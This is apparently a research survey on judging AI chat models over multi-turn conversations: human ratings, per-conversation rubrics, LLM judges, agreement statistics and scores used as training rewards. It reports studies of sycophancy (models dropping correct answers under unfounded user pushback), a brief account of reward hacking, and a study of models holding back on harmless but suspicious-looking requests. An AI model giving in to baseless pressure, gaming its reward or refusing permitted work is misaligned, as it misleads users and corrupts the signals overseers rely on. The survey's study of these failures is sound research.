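# Judging AI Behaviour Across Multi-Turn Conversations: Human Ratings, Rubrics and Their Limits as Training Signals

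## What is judged in a conversation, and how agreement is measured

Multi-turn evaluation means judging how well an AI chat model behaves over a conversation of several messages, rather than how well it answers one question. These models are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each message from the user or the model is a turn, and everything before the response being judged is the conversation history. People can rate a conversation or grade it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A second language model, called an LLM judge, can also do the evaluation. Developers use the results to compare models and would also like to use them to train models, although scores are harder to use for training.

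### Failures that only the history shows

A response can be good on its own but bad in the context of its conversation. Suppose a user, Ana, is planning a Saturday dinner for six and says in her first message that one guest is allergic to nuts. The model suggests a lentil stew and advises her to cook it on Friday because it improves overnight. When she asks for a dessert, it gives her a clear and accurate recipe for almond cake. When she asks for a timetable, it tells her to cook the stew on Saturday afternoon because stews are best fresh. She then asks for a shopping list, and it gives her six items followed by four paragraphs on how to choose kitchen knives.

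Someone who saw only the cake recipe would find no fault with it, but it breaks a constraint set earlier in the conversation, which could put a guest in hospital. The timetable contradicts the earlier advice, and the part about knives drifts off topic.

Current models fail in similar ways. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in 490 scenarios with a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and reveals facts and requests bit by bit. In one scenario, a beginner wants a spreadsheet to track inventory, then adds barcode scanning, synchronisation across several locations and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a timeline to build it all in a couple of months. The tested model noticed how far the project had grown but still wrote the plan, so its reply answered the last message but failed when judged against the whole conversation. Models passed 87% to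 96% of the scenarios that tested whether they could keep track of changing facts, but on average only about 25% of those in which a request had outgrown its limits. When the researchers put all of the user's facts into a single prompt, many of the failures turned into passes, so a large part of the difficulty came from how the conversation had unfolded.

Coherence is how well a response follows from the conversation and keeps to its subject. A typical scale, from *BatchEval* (2024), gives 1 to a response that ignores the history or changes the topic drastically, 2 to one that refers to the history only generically, and 3 to one that stays on topic and clearly builds on what came before. Consistency is how well a response agrees with the model's earlier statements and with the facts and instructions the user gave. The two are kept apart because the almond cake would probably score near the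 top of the coherence scale even though it is inconsistent.

Researchers distinguish coherence from consistency in different ways. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey, divides coherence into local coherence (the response connects with its context) and global coherence (all the sentences form a logical order), and counts agreement with common sense as part of consistency. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) treats coherence with earlier utterances as part of consistency, along with adherence to a persona, factual correctness and the avoidance of repetition. "Consistency" scores from different papers may therefore measure largely different things.

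### Changed answers that are not contradictions

Some reversals are justified. If Ana had mentioned that her fridge was broken, the model would have been right to correct itself and move the stew to Saturday. If she had only asked "are you sure?" and the model had dropped its advice, it would have given in to her, which researchers call sycophancy when the user is wrong or offers no reason. A check that compares only the two statements cannot distinguish these cases from a plain contradiction, so it must also cover what happened between them.

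Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure this distinction with two rates in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. A model answers a factual question alone. If the answer is right, the user expresses doubt and suggests a wrong answer without evidence. The first rate is the share of right answers the model then abandons. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note with relevant evidence. The second rate is the share of wrong answers it then corrects. A good model has a low first rate and a high second rate. Four small open models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers on average, and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones. All four corrected a smaller share of wrong answers when the same note was presented as the user's own claim.

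Earlier tests often did not separate warranted changes of answer from unwarranted ones. According to *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns, one earlier test used a scripted rebuttal and counted any changed answer as sycophancy, and another used a fixed debate script that had the same problem.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as an idealised reference for how far an objection should change a model's confidence in its answer. The odds that the answer is right are multiplied by the probability of the new information if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident, which is odds of 9 to 1. If users object twice as often to wrong answers as to right ones, an objection cuts the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and the model should keep its answer. A reference note that is fifty times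 more likely to appear if the answer is wrong cuts them to 9 to 50, or about 15%, and the model should switch. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly in a real chat, but in clear cases a model should still reject a plainly false claim and accept a reliable correction.

### Choices in the design of an evaluation

In *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, a survey of nearly 250 sources, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort evaluation methods by where the standard of quality comes from. Annotation-based methods compare a response with labels or reference answers that people prepared beforehand. They are precise and easy to interpret, but slow and expensive, and exact matching penalises correct answers that no annotator foresaw. Annotation-free methods compute a score without such labels, often with an LLM judge. They adapt easily to new material but can be inconsistent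 or biased. They often still depend on human judgement, because researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones.

An evaluation must also set its unit, which can be one turn or the whole conversation. Guan and colleagues criticise current methods for tending to assess turns in isolation. *SKG-Eval* (2026) reproduces two judge prompts that each contain only the user's latest message and the assistant's response. A judge given such a prompt cannot catch the mistake in the almond cake example. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe a milder form of the problem in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their judge, GPT-4, struggled to locate the assistant's earlier response when they split a two-turn conversation into separate prompts. Showing it the complete conversation in one prompt largely fixed this.

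Scoring a conversation as a whole can catch problems that scoring each turn separately misses, but it gives less detail. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations with chatbots, averaging 30.3 turns, and rated each conversation afterwards on eight scales from 1 to 5. A developer can't tell from a low rating which turn caused it.

In a fixed-history evaluation, the tested model reads a finished transcript and writes the next response. In a live evaluation, the model talks with a person or a simulated user and so helps to make its own history. Fixed histories are cheap and repeatable, but two experiments from 2026 cast doubt on whether giving every model the same history is fair. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real role-playing conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's side, and rewrote the character's side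 to be better or worse. Four models then continued the conversations. The better history raised their mean score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse one lowered it by about 0.13. These effects are modest, but they are unrelated to the models' own ability.

Chen and colleagues found a larger effect. They picked pairs of models in which one passed a scenario live and the other failed it, then gave each model the other's transcript up to the last response. The model that had failed now passed in 62.5% of cases, and the model that had passed now failed in 60.4%. No verdict changed when a model continued its own transcript. Because the researchers chose only pairs with opposite verdicts, these figures don't show how often verdicts would change in general. In a separate comparison, the average pass rate fell only slightly, from 36.5% live to 32.5% with fixed histories. Borrowed histories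 may be good enough to estimate a rough average but still lead to the wrong verdict on a particular model in a particular conversation.

In live evaluation, the simulated user can also affect scores. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, compares an ideal user, who is always clear and right about the problem, with one who changes over the session. Three of four agents scored higher with the ideal user, one rising from 0.580 to 0.656, while the fourth scored lower. Ideal users are rare. In 13,530 real sessions, 0.72% of users stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row on one issue. In *TurnFlow*, by contrast, swapping the language model behind the simulated user changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%.

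The form of the judgment matters too. A rating scores each response separately, so it needs only one judgment per response, but Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge changes. For a preference, the judge picks the better of two responses. This is easier, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for ten models to 1,225 for fifty. A yes/no verdict records whether a response meets a stated condition. In *TurnFlow*, an LLM extracts evidence from the final response, and ordinary code then checks it against required and forbidden elements. Such a verdict is easy to audit, provided the conditions are sound. When people checked 100 of TurnFlow's scenario specifications, they accepted 87 on every count.

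### From two turns to longer tests

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, became the standard early benchmark (a shared set of test cases with a scoring rule). It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and each question has two turns. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The second request depends on the first, but with only two turns a model has little chance to forget anything.

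The same circle of researchers also ran Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor chats with two anonymous models at once and votes for the better one. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for preferences because it is hard to get a crowd of strangers to follow one grading rubric. They turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *s* and sets the probability that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A)). A model with a one-point lead should therefore win about 73% of votes against its rival. By January 2024 the site had gathered 243,329 conversations from about 90,000 users. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, where a turn must mean a user's message plus the reply, so at least two in three ended after one exchange. The votes therefore provide plenty of evidence about first answers but little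 about answers late in a long conversation.

Longer conversations came into use after MT-Bench, although dialogue researchers had already worked with long chats, as in the 2022 study of undergraduates. *ShareChat* (2025) contains 142,808 conversations from five chatbot platforms, with an average of 4.62 turns. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) uses conversations by hired writers that average 5.6 exchanges, or about 11 messages. MultiChallenge (2025) grades the last response of a longer conversation against criteria that people wrote for it. *TurnWise* (2026) tries to isolate conversational skill by comparing a model's response in a conversation with the same model's response to an equivalent single prompt. A win rate below 50% for the response in the conversation means that the conversation made the model worse.

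Length alone does not make a test of interaction. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, audited 16 benchmarks, most of them tests of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what people want from it. They distinguish evidence about the model, about single responses, about interactions and about the deployed system, and find that most of it concerns responses. Two outside coders marked each benchmark 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (explicitly measured) on eight properties:

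- clarifying vague requests
- letting the user steer the process
- helping the user check the answer
- retaining context across turns
- building shared understanding
- sharing the work of repairing misunderstandings
- adapting to the particular user
- realism of the workflow

Only four of the benchmarks qualified as interactional. CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user, Rifts covers clarification, τ-bench covers agents that use tools under a company's policies, and Common Ground covers joint work and repair. MT-Bench scores 2 for retaining context and no more than 1 on anything else, while Chatbot Arena scores 1 for retaining context. WildBench draws on more than a million real chats and includes histories of five turns, but grades only one response against a checklist. No benchmark measured whether a model helps the user check its answer.

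The sample is small, and the researchers chose it for relevance to their argument. Their eight properties leave out self-contradiction, so the audit does not count how many benchmarks test consistency. Its general findings fit the comparison in *TurnFlow*, where the user reacts to the tested model in only three of seven earlier multi-turn benchmarks.

### Agreement between raters

A judgment is of little use if a second rater would disagree with it. The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. In the MT-Bench study, pairs of human experts agreed on 63% of first turns and 67% of second turns when a tie was a possible answer, where random choice would give 33%. Without ties they agreed on 81% and 82%, where random choice would give 50%. Leaving out ties removed about a third of the votes, presumably the close calls, but people tend to quote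 these higher figures.

Random choice is a poor baseline when nearly everything passes. Cohen's kappa therefore estimates chance agreement from the raters' own habits:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and negative values are worse than chance. Take 100 responses, of which two raters each pass 90:

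| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 82 | 8 |
| First rater fails | 8 | 2 |

Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 responses and agree on 84. If they had each passed 90% at random, they would be expected to both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the responses and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each rater had passed 50 and failed 50, the same 84 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.68.

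Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example of 60 eye examinations with 88% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.18 if nearly all the shared verdicts are "yes" and 0.77 if they are split evenly between "yes" and "no". In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox appears once one category exceeds about 60% of cases.

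The low kappa still reflects real disagreement. In the worked example, each rater failed ten responses, but they had only two of those in common. If the purpose is to catch the rare response that breaks a conversation, the raters disagree about most of the responses that matter. A stronger objection to kappa is that it is unstable with so few failures. If the raters had shared four failures instead of two, it would have tripled to 0.33. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures for this reason. The audit's coders had 92% raw agreement and a higher kappa, 0.85 over the 88 scores of the main audit, because their marks were less lopsided.

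Agreement between raters does not show that they are right. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing an LLM judge by its accuracy on each class, rather than its agreement with another rater, when the correct verdicts are known. If the first rater above were always right, the second would correctly identify 91% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones. The average of the two is 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

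For ratings and rankings, researchers often report a rank correlation, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that the raters order the same way minus the share they order differently, so it runs from −1 to 1. If one rater ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and tau is 0.67. A judge who always scores one point lower than a person has a perfect rank correlation with that person but no exact agreement. This doesn't affect a ranking, but it is a serious problem when responses must reach a pass mark. The choice of items also matters, because a judge can rank ten models correctly by their average scores while being wrong about many individual responses.

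### Measuring a model and training it

In reinforcement learning, a model generates a response or a conversation (a rollout), a scorer assigns it a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a learned scorer that Guan and colleagues describe as an approximate "quality meter". A judge who errs at random on one response in ten may still rank two models correctly, because the errors average out, but a model trained on a scorer's rewards can learn to exploit its errors. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Training also requires far more scoring than a benchmark, because every rollout needs a score. The source of the conversation histories matters too, and *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) distinguishes training on fixed logs from training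 on conversations the model helps to create. Even a reward that accurately measures one behaviour can make another worse if it leaves that other behaviour out. Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave in fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its wrong answers when shown evidence fell by about 50 points.

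## Studies in which people rate conversations

Automatic scorers are usually checked against human ratings, and the quality of that standard depends on how much people agree with each other. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* provides a large recent test of this agreement with UPHELD, a dataset from the freelance marketplace Upwork.

### How UPHELD collected its ratings

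Upwork hired professional writers through its own site to write both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant. In one, a gym owner helps a client choose a trainer, and in others, an adviser helps a student pick a major or a tutor works through a maths problem. The collection has 800 conversations with 9,203 turns.

The researchers cut the conversations off at successive points and had language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, write the next message. Raters saw the conversation history, the writer's own next message (the reference) and a model's response, without knowing where either had come from. They answered three questions:

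- Content: does the response give roughly the same information as the reference? (1 to 5)
- Style: do the two sound like the same person? (1, 3 or 5)
- Reasonableness: leaving the reference aside, is the response a reasonable way to continue? (yes or no)

The last question is yes/no because people in a pilot study struggled to rank one reasonable response above another. Five people rated each of about 30,700 responses, giving 153,578 labels, with one person's three scores counted as one label. These totals come from the body of the paper and differ from those in its abstract.

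The researchers also included two controls, a paraphrase of the reference and a random message. Raters gave the paraphrase the highest scores and the random message the lowest, so they were evidently paying attention.

Even so, the average kappa between raters was only 0.33. All five gave the same score on about a quarter of items, and they agreed most on the two controls. The share of unanimous items is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Five people answering at random would all agree on one in 16 yes/no questions, but on only one in 625 five-point questions. If each said yes 90% of the time regardless of the response, they would be unanimous on 59% of yes/no questions. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five raters gave identical scores for overall quality to 45% of dialogues between students and chatbots, a higher share than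 in UPHELD. The difference may come from the scale or the dialogues rather than from better raters.

### Content scores measure resemblance

Only one of the three questions, the one on reasonableness, is about the quality of the response. In one dialogue, a student asks how much money Janet has if she starts with five dollars, spends three and gets $1.50 back. In the writer's version, the assistant answers $3.50 and offers to explain. The model works through the sum step by step and also gets $3.50. One rater called the model's response reasonable but gave it 2 out of 5 for content and the lowest score for style.

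The instructions encouraged this. A response that contained everything in the reference plus further relevant detail could get at most 3 for content. Raters were also told to give an unreadable response a 3, so it could score the same as a correct answer with more detail than the reference.

This helps explain why GPT-3.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-4o, which surprised the researchers. When people looked again at 60 turns on which the two models' scores differed, they found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging. Some of that is a real fault in a chat, but the content scale would have penalised the extra words whether or not they made the chat worse. The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama model on some of the writers' dialogues, and its content and style scores rose by about 40%, to roughly the level of GPT-5. It had learned to write more like Upwork's writers, which doesn't necessarily make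 it better at conversation.

The researchers anticipated the objection that a good response need not match the reference. They argue that practical tasks leave little room for variety, since people mostly agree on how to make a Caesar salad even if they disagree about which salad is best. To test this, they had GPT-4o write two responses to each of 100 UPHELD turns and 100 open-ended questions, then judge whether each pair had similar content. The pairs matched 93% of the time for UPHELD and 74% for the open-ended questions. But this mostly shows that GPT-4o repeats itself on practical tasks, not that a second good assistant would say what the writer said. The answer about Janet also suggests that raters can mark a response down for its content even when that content is acceptable.

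### Automatic measures against the raters

The researchers then checked how well automatic measures predicted the human scores. The simplest measures count the words two messages share. Embedding similarity converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the two lists are. The researchers also tried an LLM judge with four prompts, and trained statistical models to combine all the measures into one prediction.

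The table gives correlations with human content scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation. Besides UPHELD, the researchers collected ratings for two existing sets of dialogues, LLM Arena and Topical-Chat. In LLM Arena, the reference was the model response that most voters had preferred. Topical-Chat consists of conversations between people.

| Measure | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
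|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| LLM judge, yes/no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, yes/no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 with explanation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Combination (random forest) | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Combination (linear regression) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

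The researchers conclude that LLM judges are weak evaluators of longer conversations. The table makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Raters scored resemblance to a reference, which is what embedding similarity measures, so a judge that was excellent at spotting bad responses could still do poorly on this test.

All four prompts included the writer's message, although the abstract calls the judges "reference-free", which would mean they had to guess what the writer had said. The judges therefore did not lack information, but the prompts were part of the problem. The yes/no prompt with an explanation asked whether the continuation seemed natural and human, which is not what the raters had to decide. It also labelled the writer's message, rather than the model's, as the "continuation", so a judge that followed it literally would have assessed the wrong text. That prompt produced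 the lowest correlation of the four, 0.23.

But bad prompts can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers gave the judge the instructions they had written for the human raters, its correlation on content was 0.36, slightly below the 0.40 from their best prompt. They do not name the model behind the judge, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to other models. The correlations are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers used one statistic for numerical measures and others for yes/no and categorical ones. On Topical-Chat the ranking was reversed, with the yes/no judge at 0.57 and embedding similarity at 0.40.

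The reasonableness scores would have been a fairer test of judgment, but they varied too little, with every model scoring well above 80% of the maximum. No single measure had a correlation above 0.17 with these scores on UPHELD, and the researchers treat them mainly as a sanity check. UPHELD therefore does not show whether an LLM judge can recognise a poor response in a conversation.

The combined measures do better than single ones but are less reliable on other data. The paper puts the random forest's gain over the best single measure at 30% to 40%, but its own figures give about 9% on content and 49% on style. Most of that gain disappeared on other data, with the correlation for style falling from 0.61 on UPHELD to 0.04 on LLM Arena. Linear regression held up much better on content but also dropped on style, from 0.50 to 0.28. A developer who used the random forest as a reward for a different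 kind of conversation could end up training on a score that barely tracks human opinion.

The judges did much better where the raters agreed. In a separate analysis of content scores, the yes/no judge had a correlation of 0.33 over all items and 0.83 on those where all five raters gave the same score. On those unanimous items it beat a word-overlap measure, which reached 0.68. Some of this improvement is unavoidable, since no judge can closely predict scores that are partly random. The unanimous items also probably include many easy ones, such as the random messages. Still, the result shows that a low correlation with human ratings can come from unreliable ratings as well as from a poor judge.

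### Ratings that are mostly positive

Raters can accept nearly everything they are shown and still disagree about the exceptions. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that holds back on a harmless but suspicious-looking request becomes more helpful once the user clarifies it. A language model wrote the user's follow-up messages from a fixed plan of moves, such as explaining the purpose or pushing back. To check whether these messages sounded natural, the researchers recruited 38 people online and had three of them rate each message on a four-point scale.

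At least two of the three raters called 82.1% of the 421 messages natural, and all three called only 2.6% unnatural. But agreement between the raters was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.057). The share of messages each rater called natural ranged from 11.9% to 100%.

The majority figure is weak evidence about the individual messages. If three raters ignored the messages and each answered "natural" at random 73% of the time, a majority would call 82% of messages natural, and all three would call 2% unnatural. Both figures are very close to what the study found.

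Zheng, Morgan and colleagues attribute the low kappa to fine gradations in a subjective judgment, noting that raters were at opposite ends of the scale in only 14.2% of the disagreements. That is good evidence that few messages struck people as terrible. The ratings therefore support the claim that people generally accept the simulated user, which is all the researchers needed. But they would be a poor training signal for naturalness, because they hardly show which messages are unnatural.

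*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers about a user, contains a more extreme case. Two annotators checked whether 400 requests were answerable. One rejected three and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed on 97.75% of the requests, but kappa comes out at about −0.01. Using the same materials, the annotators also judged whether a stored preference applied to the situation at all, and the answers were more evenly divided. They agreed on 99.25% of these cases, and kappa was 0.985.

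### Turns and whole conversations

UPHELD's raters judged one response at a time. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had people judge both single turns and whole conversations, and collected 32,459 preference annotations. The conversations mix text and images, as when a user asks for a living-room design and then wants the sofa in dark grey. Annotators scored each turn from 0 to 3 on the match between text and image, image quality, contextual coherence and text quality. They scored the whole conversation on awareness of context, helpfulness and completeness, handling of the crucial steps, the match between text and images, and consistency of style. They also chose the better of two turns and the better of two conversations.

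People agreed 83% to 86% of the time on the turn-level dimensions and 81% to 84% on the conversation-level ones, so judging a whole conversation apparently reduced agreement only slightly. However, these figures are not corrected for chance, and several of the project's rules would have raised them. Annotators could set aside highly subjective tasks, such as creative writing, and pairs of nearly identical answers. If only one turn contained an image, they gave style consistency full marks by default. Reviewers also sent back annotations with low agreement to be redone. These rules make sense for building a clean dataset, but they remove many of the cases in which people would have disagreed.

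Asking annotators to explain their scores in writing also raised agreement, by 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points on the three dimensions for which the researchers report a comparison. This is less than the 5 to 10 points they claim. Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully, or it may lead them to settle on the same obvious features.

The researchers then trained models to predict human preferences over either single turns or whole conversations, and tested each model on the other kind. Models trained on whole conversations predicted preferences over turns better than the reverse. The researchers suggest that people's overall wishes are stable, while their reactions to a single turn depend more on context. In a separate comparison, however, modelling turn-level preferences matched human judgment better than modelling conversation-level preferences directly.

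Overall preferences are also a poor way to find inconsistency. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for model outputs with the errors they had marked. Refusals influenced the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less effect. Training on such scores therefore only weakly discourages a model from contradicting itself.

Asking about each kind of error separately should help, although the answers may not be fully independent. The same study suggests that raters may form a quick overall impression and then find more errors in a response they already dislike. This could also partly explain the close relationship in *INTERMT* between overall helpfulness and awareness of context.

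### When disagreement is error and when it is opinion

People agree most when the question is narrow and the transcript contains the answer, such as whether a stored preference applies. They agree moderately on broader questions about how an assistant behaved. In *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice assistants recover from interruptions, kappa between raters was 0.43 and 0.40 on the two questions. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), three of the paper's authors used shared guidelines to judge coherence, meaning whether simulated users' messages followed from the conversation. They described their agreement as moderate even on this question, based on a statistic that is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided answers.

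Raters agree least on general impressions. In *Online vs Offline* (2024), outsiders read and rated conversations with social chatbots. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Ratings by the people who had held the conversations showed differences between the chatbots that mostly did not appear in the outsiders' ratings.

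Low agreement can have several causes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should try to remove disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes (noise), but record disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience (signal). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, while others form one on the spot. Their answers can look like diversity of opinion even though they don't reflect settled opinions.

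Asking the same person twice helps to tell these apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of two responses after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 58.6% of those where their first preference had been slight. The sample is small, but if people often disagree with their own earlier choices, high agreement between different people is unlikely. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for their later tests, which makes the data more reliable but leaves out close comparisons.

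Low agreement between raters can be the fault of the question. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) found low agreement when people rated how specific a chatbot's response was. Asking instead how informative the response was, with clearer examples, produced a much higher kappa of 0.31. Agreement rose because the raters had a better idea of what the researchers wanted, not because their standards had fundamentally changed.

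Another approach is to ask raters about their disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments in context, annotators discussed the cases where they had differed. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different but compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from mistakes or compatible answers, and most of the rest came from different readings of the comment.

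Filtering out unusual raters is risky. *IHBench* tested each annotator against the majority of the others to find careless ones. This catches people who click at random, but such a test could also flag a careful person with a minority view. One rater in *Useless but Safe?* found only 11.9% of messages natural. That person may have misread the scale or just been very strict, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

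Experts can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses using the same rubric, after practising how to apply it consistently. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure for which 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where safety matters most. Interviews suggested that each had a coherent clinical philosophy, with different views on risk and on how directive a model should be. People can construct such explanations afterwards, so the interviews don't prove that every difference was principled. But careless mistakes would not explain why the psychiatrists disagreed most in these cases.

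Raters show similar splits over ordinary preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets and traced many of the disputes to taste in style or to different views about how a model should refuse. The public version of one dataset had left out the examples with high disagreement. Removing them makes the remaining labels look cleaner, but it also keeps a model from learning that users want different things.

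In the dinner example, two raters might disagree about whether the almond cake breaks Ana's instruction about nuts. One of them has missed something, and pointing to her first message should settle it. They might also disagree about whether four paragraphs on kitchen knives are a welcome extra. Both may have read the conversation correctly, and a better guideline would only tell them whose taste to apply. Averaging their scores makes sense in the first case if adding more raters is likely to outweigh the mistake. In the second case, averaging gives the model a middling reward for a response that one user would like and another would not.

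## Rubrics written by people for each conversation

Graders can avoid some of these disputes if someone decides in advance what a good response must contain. For Ana's dessert, that person could write "Is the recipe free of nuts?", and two graders with different tastes would probably give the same answer. A rubric written for one conversation is called an instance-level rubric. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built the *MultiChallenge* benchmark around such rubrics at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models.

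### Four ways to fail on the last turn

MultiChallenge has 273 conversations of at most ten turns, with an average of five turns and about 1,230 words. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the tested model writes the next response. Every conversation belongs to one of four categories.

In the 69 conversations on instruction retention, the user gives an instruction in the first message, says that it applies throughout, and never contradicts it. In one, a user organising a film festival for children tells the model never to suggest films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Later the user asks for historical films about different cultures, and the model has to keep to the age limit without a reminder.

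Inference memory is the largest category, with 113 conversations. The user mentions a fact early on, and the last request depends on it without referring to it. In one conversation, the user asks for an Italian restaurant in Chicago for dinner with a girlfriend and mentions that she has a nut allergy. After choosing a restaurant, the user asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. The researchers left out direct questions, such as whether the girlfriend has an allergy, because a model could answer those by looking up the fact, which is easier than noticing that the allergy matters to a request for dessert.

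In reliable versioned editing (41 conversations), the user and the model revise a text several times, and then the user goes back to an earlier version. For example, after several changes to a schedule, one user refers to "the plan we had before we adjusted the workshop's ending time". The model has to work out which version that was, copy it accurately and make the new change.

The last 50 conversations test what the researchers call self-coherence, which is mostly consistency in the sense used here. In one, a model explains how to set up an e-reader and tells the user to register the device after connecting it to wifi. The user later says that the device is connected, so the only thing left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models of the time agreed, contradicting the earlier instruction to register the device. The user had given no reason to skip registration, so the contradiction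 was not justified.

### From a machine's draft to a finished test

Language models wrote the first drafts of the conversations. One model, the planner, received a topic, an invented persona and a description of a failure category, and planned a conversation likely to produce that kind of failure. A second model played the user, and a third, picked at random from six leading models, played the assistant. The planner checked for a failure and revised its plan as the conversation went on. The system saved the conversation for editing if a failure occurred and discarded it if none had occurred by the turn limit.

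Trained annotators then edited or rejected each draft. They checked that the conversation fitted its category and sounded natural, and that the models' failures were fair. They kept a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed it. Two layers of reviewers, who had not written any of the examples, checked the result. The edited conversations differed from the drafts by about a quarter on a measure of text similarity. Starting from a draft roughly halved the time an annotator needed.

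Finally, the annotator wrote a yes-or-no question about the model's response. Current language models had to be able to answer it using only that response.

### The person who writes the question does the remembering

For the desserts, the question was "does any of the dessert recipes suggested in this response contain any nuts?" A judge can answer this from the recipes without knowing about the girlfriend or her allergy, because the annotator has already found the relevant fact in the conversation and worked out what it implies for the response. The judge still needs some knowledge, for example that marzipan contains almonds, but not the ability that the benchmark tests.

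Under the paper's rule, "yes" means a pass, but this question is worded so that "yes" means the recipe contains nuts. Applying the rule literally would pass the dangerous recipes and fail the safe ones, so a grading program must have the passing answer specified for each question.

To test the method, the researchers compared two kinds of LLM judge with human raters, who had graded the six models' responses. One judge received the annotator's question, and the other received the whole conversation and the category's general pass/fail criteria. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human raters.

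| Category | Whole conversation and general criteria | Question written for the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 44% | 92% |
| Inference memory | 38% | 95% |
| Reliable versioned editing | 32% | 95% |
| Self-coherence | 31% | 94% |
| Overall | 37% | 94% |

The paper gives the overall figures as 37.33% and 93.95% in one place, 36.01% and 93.91% in another, and 36% and 93% in a third. These differences are too small to matter, given the large gap between the two judges.

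The 37% agreement is surprisingly low, because human raters passed only about 23% of the responses, so a judge that failed every response would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. For agreement to be that low, the judge with general criteria must have passed at least half of the responses that people failed. The paper reports only raw agreement, but its pass rates allow a rough estimate of kappa, which is about 0.83 for the judge with the written question and at most 0.1 for the judge with general criteria.

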